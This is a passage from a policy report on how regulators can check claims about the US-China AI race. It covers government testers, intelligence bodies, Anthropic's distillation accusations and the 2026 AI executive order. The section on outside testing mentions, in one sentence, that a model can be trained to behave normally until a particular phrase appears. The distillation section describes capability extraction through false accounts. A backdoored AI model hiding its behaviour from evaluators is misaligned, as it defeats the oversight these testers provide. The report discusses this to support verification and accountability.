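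Trade secrecy mostly limits what the public learns. The AI Office receives nearly everything it is entitled to, but must keep business secrets confidential. ZwillGen notes that companies in California can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law.

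Much of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how to get dangerous help from B's model would itself be dangerous, and publishing each company's exact position could encourage its competitors to cut corners. But B can't correct a false claim about its safeguards if it never sees the claim. A regulator could ask B to respond in confidence, then publish only whether the evidence supported A's decision.

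## Who can check a claim about a foreign rival?

A regulator can ask Company B to respond in confidence only if it has some power over B. California and New York can't make a company in Hangzhou hand over its files, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. The European Commission can question a Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU. But a developer with few European customers could leave the EU market, and Europeans could still use the copies of its open-weight model they had already downloaded.

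Some of the best evidence about a foreign rival is secret. Intelligence agencies may learn about an unreleased model from an informant or an intercepted message, and publishing that information could expose the source. Most staff at regulators have no security clearance. Even those with clearance would struggle to use the evidence, because a company facing a penalty can normally see the case against it. A developer that works for the military may have cleared employees who know more than its regulator does. It can then claim that its proof is classified without the regulator being able to check.

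### What outsiders can test and what they must infer

Tests of an open-weight model show only the minimum it is capable of, since another tester might get better results. They don't show which chips the developer used, where the training data came from or what the developer is building next. A developer can also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in its joint report of November 2026 that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

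Nobody outside China can test a model that a Chinese company keeps private. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, 2026) that the true gap may therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A secret programme is even harder to assess, and foreigners would have to infer it from chip purchases, electricity demand, cooling equipment and researchers' movements.

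Several public bodies can see parts of this picture.

| Body | What it can observe | Does it publish? | What a domestic regulator can use | Does it also promote industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Released Chinese models; some American models before release | It did until summer 2026 | Published reports | Yes |
| UK AISI | Released Chinese models; some American models before release | Yes, selectively | Published reports | Its parent department does |
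| US intelligence agencies | Communications, informants, satellite images | A yearly threat assessment | In practice, the public part | No, but their director now does |
| Commerce Department's export office | Licence applications, shipments, some inspections abroad | Occasional estimates and penalties | What it publishes; licence files are confidential | Yes |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony from companies in the United States; secret briefings | Yes, sometimes with secret annexes | The public part | No formal duty |
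| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Hearings, public sources, information from federal agencies | A yearly report | The public part | No formal duty |

### The government testers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the United States has to a public referee. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. That title uses the center's new name, which dates from the autumn of 2026. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains that Donald Trump ordered federal agencies that September to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

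CAISI cannot compel developers to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It made the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described agreements that give CAISI access to models before and after release and waive the terms of service, so that it can try to defeat the safeguards. CAISI has no comparable access to unreleased Chinese models, so comparing an unreleased American model with the best public Chinese one would exaggerate the American lead.

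The agreements also provide for CAISI to share its results confidentially. It leads a federal taskforce on AI and national security, which passes findings to national security agencies. In March, the taskforce's members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the two federal agencies best placed to question a developer's statements to customers and investors, were not members, so they were not part of its discussions of the test results.

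CAISI must also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A body with that job might be tempted to rate Chinese models too low, or too high if its superiors wanted an argument against regulation at home. The best reassurance so far is that UK AISI, using its own tests, found the same four-month lag in GLM-5.2's short-task hacking ability as CAISI did. However, the two bodies work together, so this check isn't fully independent.

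CAISI has become less stable and less open since then. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out director Collin Burns after four days over his ties to Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

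Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some people outside the agency think this could bring it more influence and money. But Kratsios had publicly accused Moonshot AI of copying American models, and if CAISI later examined that accusation, its evaluators would be checking a claim made by their supervisor.

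UK AISI has more money than CAISI and still publishes. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department also tries to attract AI investment to Britain and has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to favour the United States over China, but it depends on American companies' goodwill for access to their unreleased models. It isn't a regulator, and regulators elsewhere can use only what it publishes or agrees to share.

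### Intelligence agencies and a Pentagon committee

American intelligence agencies have the best chance of learning about secret Chinese work, and their analysts, unlike companies, must follow standards for sourcing and expressing uncertainty. According to The Cipher Brief, the annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the AI leader by 2030. A regulator couldn't tell from either judgement whether a three-month safety review would make an American company lose its lead. To answer that, the agencies would need to estimate the gap in months, state their confidence and explain how they treated models that China has not released.

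The national security community can miss advances by foreign rivals. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who wants closer attention to Chinese AI, wrote in March 2026 that DeepSeek had caught much of that community by surprise the year before. DeepSeek had been publishing its models and methods, so secrecy wasn't the only problem.

Intelligence analysts are supposed to work independently of political considerations. That became harder to guarantee in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. Clayton now oversees both the agencies that judge how close China is to the US in AI and a policy that would gain support if China looked close. He may not influence the analysts' conclusions, but his dual role makes it more important that they publish their reasoning and any disagreements.

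Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee that must, among other things, assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence authorization act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee and requires it to meet at least every three months. The deputy defence secretary must send Congress its findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends in December 2027.

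Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know what the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so both could have happened without public notice. The committee appears to have published nothing since. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will hand the work to subordinates who write a report just to meet the deadline.

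Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon, the committee's parent department, how well it could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, how large it thought the current gap was, and what it would need to know to estimate the gap more precisely. He also asked whether it could detect AI systems in secret data centres, and how China might hide the signs. His office published the questions in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Clear public answers would do more to test developers' claims than another general statement that China is a serious competitor.

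The committee's one obvious weakness as a judge of such claims is that all its members come from the Defense Department. They include the second-ranking officers of most of the armed services, which may get larger budgets if the threat looks large. The Air Force had a similar incentive when it gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles.

### Chips, hearings and reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced chips and investigates smuggling. It can see what companies apply to sell and sometimes inspects the buyers, though inspections in China need the Chinese government's cooperation. The bureau could use its findings to test a claim that a rival has enough computing power to overtake an American developer. In June 2025, the bureau's head told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, which other analysts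 could compare with their own estimates. But the law generally keeps licence applications confidential. The department also promotes American exports, so it has reasons both to restrict chip sales and to encourage them.

Congressional committees have no more power over a company in Beijing than California does, but they can question its American customers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China did so in a seven-month investigation of Chinese AI models. Yeni Safak reported in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* that Airbnb said it used Alibaba models in customer support, and that Anysphere had built the main model in its coding product Cursor on one from Moonshot. This is good evidence of how widely Americans use Chinese AI, but the customers know much less about what Moonshot or Alibaba is developing.

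The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission can gather scattered evidence by collecting testimony and asking federal agencies for information, but it doesn't test models itself. A regulator should check the evidence behind the commission's findings before relying on them, because in 2024 it made an unsupported statement about a Chinese race to AGI.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using false accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. This is an unusually specific claim for these bodies to check. OpenAI sent similar charges against DeepSeek to the House committee on China the same month.

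Anthropic's totals differed greatly between the companies. The percentages below treat its minimum figures as exact.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What Anthropic said linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 79% | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 21% | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
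| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1% | Shared payment methods, coordinated traffic, and metadata traced to particular researchers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three in Washington, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the 16 million exchanges, so anyone citing that total as evidence about DeepSeek is relying mostly on other companies' traffic.

Anthropic said it was publishing so that the evidence would be "available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Its post described its methods and gave an approximate example of a suspicious prompt, but didn't include the records a reader would need to repeat the attribution. Anthropic had reasons to keep those records private, since they could contain customers' data and help offenders avoid detection. It shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and said that unnamed industry partners had confirmed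 some of its findings.

Those recipients could check whether the same accounts or addresses appeared in their own systems. An independent auditor would need more, including a sample of the exchanges, the rule for classifying them and any evidence for an innocent explanation. Anthropic reported that resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Engineers at a Chinese company might also secretly use Claude to write ordinary software, which would break Anthropic's rules without copying the model's abilities. Tens of thousands of nearly identical requests aimed at one skill would be hard to explain that way, so an auditor would want to know how many of the 16 million exchanges fitted that pattern.

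Even an exact count of the exchanges would not show how much they helped. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The House committees went further in November and found that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. To support either statement, an investigator would have to estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without the extraction.

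The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to their effect, because some were used to grade answers and one good example can be worth many poor ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to teach several smaller models to reason. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, so they could plausibly have had a large effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000, but may still be useful for a narrow skill.

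Outsiders could learn more from the models themselves. If a Chinese open-weight model repeats Claude's characteristic phrases, it may have trained on Claude's outputs, but it may also have picked up the phrases from text that people posted online. A hidden statistical pattern in Claude's answers would be a better test. Researchers have shown that such a pattern can leave detectable traces in a model trained on text that contains it. Anthropic's post doesn't report a test of this kind, though the company said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying the model.

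Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls. It reasoned that Chinese progress seems to show that the controls have failed only because people overlook the copying, and that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. The second point supports limiting chips, but the first also suggests that better account security could protect some of the American lead without new export limits. Fortune (2026) noted that the boundary between theft and standard industry practice was unclear. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the copying by competitors.

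None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, and none appears to have published a detailed reply since. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, called later American charges of distillation groundless. Chinese commentators it spoke to blamed politics and American companies' fear of cheaper competitors. That might explain why Americans make the charge, but it doesn't address Anthropic's evidence about payments and researchers' accounts.

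American officials raised the issue again in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that White House officials said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's most powerful model. Outsiders can partly check the timing. If the officials meant Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, Moonshot had at most about six weeks to copy it. That is short but possible, because Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

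Kratsios also suggested that Moonshot had evaded the limits on Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department opened a formal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the administration was reportedly considering restrictions on foreign open-weight models. A group of 179 start-ups objected that a ban would protect the American AI giants from competition. Before Kimi K3 appeared, the administration had considered restricting several Chinese AI companies but dropped the idea because officials feared it would stifle innovation, according to Straight Arrow News.

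The House committees' report of 20 November gave the charges some support from outside the companies. According to Yeni Safak, it cited federal investigations that had found Chinese developers using false accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' outputs. The committees recommended penalties for illicit copying and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The report has a classified annex. If the best evidence is there, Congress may be able to judge it, but a state attorney general or a European official probably can't.

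### Letting outsiders check more

The quickest improvement would be for intelligence agencies to publish more useful summaries. Without naming any source, they could give a range for the gap in months, their level of confidence, their main disagreements and the events that would change the estimate. The agencies already produce unclassified assessments, and the Pentagon committee's report provides an opportunity in January 2027. The danger is that they would publish selectively. In 2002, before the Iraq war, the public version of an American intelligence assessment left out some of the doubts in the secret one. An inspector general or a bipartisan group of legislators with clearance could compare the two versions and certify that the public one was fair.

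Shared evaluations are also largely ready, at least for released models. CAISI and UK AISI have already tested Kimi K3 together. They could run the same secret tasks on every important Chinese and American model and let regulators submit questions, such as whether a rival's model would help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators would receive an answer and a description of the method, but not the dangerous details. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Regular testing would help officials avoid both, but CAISI would have to start publishing again.

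Chip-location checks would provide evidence about a rival's resources. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time taken for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. A slower reply proves little, because the network may simply have been busy.

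A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with some form of location check. Nvidia later developed location software that customers could choose to install. Location checks are therefore close to practical use on new chips, but they mostly can't cover the older chips already in China. They also wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, or show what a chip was doing.

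Checking an international agreement to limit AI development would require much more. Inspectors would have to count the chips in declared data centres, find out roughly what the chips were doing and look for undeclared sites. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat short parts of the training to check the developer's account. This might reveal a forbidden training run without giving inspectors the finished model. However, the equipment would have to withstand tampering by a government that owned the data centre.

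Parts of such a system exist, but no two rival governments have used one to monitor frontier AI. Small secret sites would be hard to find, especially if developers learned to train good models with fewer chips. In September, the United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel, which could help them explain an accident but gives neither side a right to inspect the other. Even if negotiators started on inspections now, they would finish too late to test a claim that a Chinese company will catch up within six months.

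## What happened when officials and courts were given such claims?

Officials usually have to act on a claim about a rival long before anyone could inspect the rival's data centres. In May 2026 Donald Trump called off an order on testing new AI models hours before he was due to sign it, saying that it might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In some other disputes, opponents could answer such claims and decision-makers had to give reasons. That process took far longer, but it left a record of which parts of the claims withstood challenge.

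### The order Trump didn't sign in May

The order was a response to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed banks and government officials that spring. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

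Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but kept his influence, reportedly called him to object. Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, writes that officials had thought Sacks supported the order. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk replied that he spoke to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. But Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the denials come from people who might not want to be blamed for stopping a security measure.

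It is also uncertain how much the lead over China mattered to Trump. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Politico reported that some chief executives had planned to send deputies to the ceremony, which may have annoyed him.

According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which draws on Politico, Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that any federal review could slow them down and give China an advantage, and that a voluntary review might later become compulsory. The first point was largely true, since several companies had agreements with CAISI, the government's testing centre. The second depends on how long a review would delay a release. The third is a forecast about American politics, so information about China could not confirm or refute it.

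Other officials used the foreign threat to argue for more control. Some said that without a review China could use the new models to attack the United States. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Both sides could therefore agree that China was dangerous and still disagree about the order. To choose between the two sides, Trump needed to know how long the review would take and how many serious security flaws it would help fix.

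A source told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order. This is some evidence that a leading developer didn't expect the review to ruin it, although a company might also support a mild review in the hope of avoiding a strict one.

### Two nearly identical texts

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving the order, together with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever because their models would only become more powerful. After a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, Trump approved the text on Monday evening because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review.

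Gizmodo published the leaked May draft in full, so anyone can compare it with the White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Duty to take part | None | None |
| Compulsory licensing or approval of models | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
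| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the National Security Agency, using a secret benchmark | The same |
| Officials consulted on the design | Several, including the director of NIST | The same, but NIST's director now acts for the commerce secretary |

The other differences are small changes of wording. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed order "practically the same document" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the May version as having stricter requirements, but only the 90-day period was stricter. Axios also reported that Sacks and another official had pushed for the sentence against compulsory licensing. That sentence was already in the draft Trump refused to sign, so if they got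 it added, they did so before the ceremony was called off.

Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He said companies could now comply without delaying new models, because they could do the review alongside their other release preparations. He added that lawyers had assured him the 30 days were calendar days, which mattered because "every day counts" in the AI race.

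His reasoning is sound if a company has at least 30 days of other work to do on a finished model. In that case, a 30-day review causes no delay and a 90-day review delays release by up to 60 days. If the company has no such work, the reviews delay release by 30 and 90 days. A developer with a four-month lead in released models could have lost up to three quarters of that lead under the May draft and up to a quarter under the June order. It would have lost this time only once if its research continued during the review.

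These are upper limits, since both texts use the words "up to". Participation is voluntary, and Sacks said the process was meant only for models with much greater hacking ability than earlier ones. News reports usually described the 30 days as the period before public release, but a company that followed every step might need longer, because after the review the model goes to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, before everyone else.

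Frazier and Rozenshtein cite another practical argument for a shorter review, from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If the order covered all of them, the government would have about six models to test at once with 90-day reviews, but only two with 30-day reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day wait is a disadvantage in a fast race and that a voluntary scheme can become a template for a compulsory one. They would still have signed the May draft, because they think the threat of cyberattacks is serious enough to justify the delay and the risk of compulsion.

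### No estimate of the effect on the lead

Nobody in the government appears to have published an assessment of how either version would affect the American lead. The signed order opens by saying that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats that the country must lead "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". Neither document estimates how many days a review would delay a release or how far behind China is. Companies had asked for 14 days, according to Pigman, and officials settled on a figure between that and the 90 days in the draft. A secret assessment may exist, but the published documents don't mention one.

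The administration has also kept details of the review secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would receive them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had meanwhile told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect.

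Supporters and opponents of regulation both have reasons to dislike this secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, complained that the public won't learn the criteria, the names of the companies or the reasoning behind any result. It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, but there is much less reason to withhold how many days a review delays a release, which is the figure needed to judge Sacks's claim.

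### Copyright: the claim that licences would lose the race

The claim that American developers need free use of copyrighted works received a much fuller hearing. In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, invited comments on how the law should treat AI training, and it received more than 10,000. Andreessen Horowitz warned that copyright liability for AI developers would very likely cause the United States to lose its leading position. Authors, publishers and musicians responded in the same public record.

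The office published its conclusions in May 2025. It accepted that some training on copyrighted works would qualify as fair use, the American rule that allows certain copying without permission. It thought other training would not, particularly when a company used pirated copies to make products that compete with the originals. On leadership, it concluded that the United States would do best by supporting both its AI companies and its creative industries.

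The office examined a premise of the claim, that developers could not license enough material. It found that companies were already signing licences in several fields, such as music and news, but it was unsure whether licensing could work everywhere. It recommended letting the market develop before Congress stepped in. The finding on licences weakens the claim that paying for works is impossible, but it doesn't prove that paying wouldn't disadvantage developers in a race with China. The report doesn't forecast who would win that race.

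The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. Trump had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before her, so the report may not have been the cause. Perlmutter challenged her dismissal in court. In July, Trump said American companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book they learned from, because China wasn't doing so. He was free to reject the office's advice, but he didn't address its evidence on licensing.

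That June, a federal judge considered a related claim in a case thirteen authors had brought against Meta. Meta argued that a ruling against it would harm the public by holding back the technology. Judge Vince Chhabria called the suggestion that such rulings would stop AI "ridiculous". He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions of dollars from their products could pay for the works if they were as necessary as the companies said. But a court can test only what the parties present, and Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

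In Britain, Parliament demanded evidence before the government could decide whether to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The government had proposed this partly to make the country more attractive to AI companies. After a long revolt in the House of Lords, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required it to publish an economic impact assessment of its options and a report within nine months. Of those who answered its online consultation, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case and only 3 per cent backed the government's plan. Respondents chose to take part, and many came from the creative industries, so the figures show how strong the opposition was but do not measure competitiveness. When the government reported in March 2026, the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred option.

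### Google in front of a judge

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine, and share search data with competitors. The day before the hearing, a Google vice president wrote on the company's blog that these measures would hold back American innovation during a global race with China.

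For about three weeks in spring 2025, witnesses testified under oath and opposing lawyers cross-examined them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that sharing so much data would amount to giving away the company's search technology and weaken its reason to invest in research. A court can examine that claim, which is narrower than the one about China. The government called Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI. He testified that access to Google's search results would help OpenAI improve its product.

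Turley's testimony showed a gap in Google's public argument. Harm to Google isn't automatically harm to American leadership, because a measure that slows one American company may speed up another. Turley had an interest too, since OpenAI would receive the data. Mehta heard from both companies and could weigh their interests against each other, which an official who hears from only one cannot do.

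Evidence also changed what the government asked for. At first the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its investments in AI companies. Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake, objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. Its proposal also allowed data sharing only with competitors that posed no risk to national security, which addressed the fear that the data would go to a Chinese company.

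In September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or a ban on payments, but he barred exclusive contracts and made Google share some data. One reason he chose milder measures was his finding that the new AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search engine had been for decades. He relied on competition in the market and not on any finding about China, so Google got much of what it wanted without having to prove its most dramatic claim.

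### Europe delays its rules

In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules endangered Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission at first said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one.

The amended law took effect in July 2026. It postpones the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as systems that sort job applications or assess borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postpones the duties for AI built into products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models were already in force, so the delay does little for a frontier developer in a race to build AGI.

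The Commission made no full impact assessment of the delay, explaining that its changes were targeted and technical. It published a staff paper estimating what companies would save, and expected its wider package of digital reforms to save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. These savings don't show whether a European company would catch up with an American or Chinese one, because the money might go into research or to shareholders, and American companies that sell in Europe would save too.

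The Commission had a better argument for postponement that did not depend on competition from China or the United States. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, so companies would have had difficulty following the rules. Outsiders could confirm the delay by asking the bodies that write the standards.

Opponents were heard only after the Commission had made its proposal. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but warned about the delay's effect on people's rights. The European Parliament and the member states then debated and amended the text. This gave critics a public chance to change it, but they had no official estimate of how much the delay would help competitiveness or how many people it would leave less protected.

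### Chips for China

Some facts supported Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that export controls had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia also told investors that new limits on one chip, the H20, had forced it to write off 4.5 billion dollars that spring. A company risks lawsuits if it misstates such a loss. These figures show that the controls hurt Nvidia, but not that selling more chips to China would keep American AI ahead. That depends on what Chinese developers would do with the chips.

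Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. According to Bloomberg, officials had concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems, so the sales would give China little that it lacked. Outsiders would have needed to see any new estimate of Huawei's production to compare it with the limit of 200,000 chips that the export office had given Congress in June.

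The Commerce Department published the new licensing rule in January 2026. It limits sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States, and requires an American laboratory to test the chips and the exporter to certify that American customers won't face shortages. These checkable conditions address some objections. However, US export-control law exempts such rules from the usual duty to invite public comments first, and from most court challenges. The Institute for Progress had estimated that large chip sales would greatly reduce the American advantage in computing power, but the department had no legal duty to respond to that estimate before it acted.

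### Opponents, reasons and time

| Decision | Who could answer the claim | What the decision-maker published | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI models | Other officials, in private | The order and a fact sheet, with no estimate of the effect on the lead | Trump postponed it, then cut the review from 90 days to 30 |
| US Copyright Office report | Anyone, in writing | More than 100 pages of reasons | The office declined to excuse all training from copyright |
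| Google search ruling | The Justice Department, with sworn witnesses | A detailed ruling | The judge chose milder measures, for reasons other than China |
| EU delay | Critics, after the proposal | A proposal and a paper on savings, then public debate | The EU postponed the duties |
| Chip sales to China | Nobody outside government had a right to | A rule with conditions | The department allowed sales case by case |

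Five decisions can't show that hearings make officials sceptical, particularly since the cases with hearings concerned commercial law, while the order and the chips concerned national security. What each procedure added is clearer. Sworn testimony made Google's witnesses defend a narrower claim than the company had made on its blog. Written comments let the Copyright Office compare the developers' account of licensing with the publishers'. Because Europe had to publish its reasons, outsiders can see that its best argument was about late standards. The public record of the May decision contains only Trump's brief remark and what unnamed officials told reporters.

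Procedures like these can be far too slow for AI. The Copyright Office took 20 months. The government sued Google in October 2020 and got its remedies almost five years later, after chatbots had changed the market in question. A president who learns that a new model can break into banks can't wait that long, and can't discuss secret intelligence about a rival in open court. Even an honest search for more evidence helps whichever side benefits from delay.

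That is a good reply when the danger is immediate, but it fits the May decision badly. Officials had worked on the order for weeks, and postponing it delayed both a security measure and talks with China. According to WIRED, Bessent could not explore a similar framework with Beijing until the administration had settled its policy at home. In the twelve days before Trump signed, an official could have asked the five or six largest developers how long they already spent preparing a finished model for release. A two-page estimate would have shown whether 30, 60 or 90 days was likely to delay them.

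The law already lets judges and officials act first and justify the decision soon afterwards. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The judge must give reasons, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Federal agencies can skip public comments on a rule if they have good cause and publish a short explanation. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for how it had rushed three other proposals. She accepted that the Commission must sometimes act urgently, but said it must still explain and document its choices.

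A president could follow the same pattern by postponing an order for two weeks, stating which fact about the rival led to the delay, and having someone outside the dispute check that fact before the two weeks ended. If the evidence were secret, legislators with clearance could check it.

Officials can also check the claim after the event, since each model that goes through the 30-day review will show whether Sacks was right that it causes no delay. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are meant to monitor the models' safety, but they could also record when each model was ready, when the government returned it and when customers got it.
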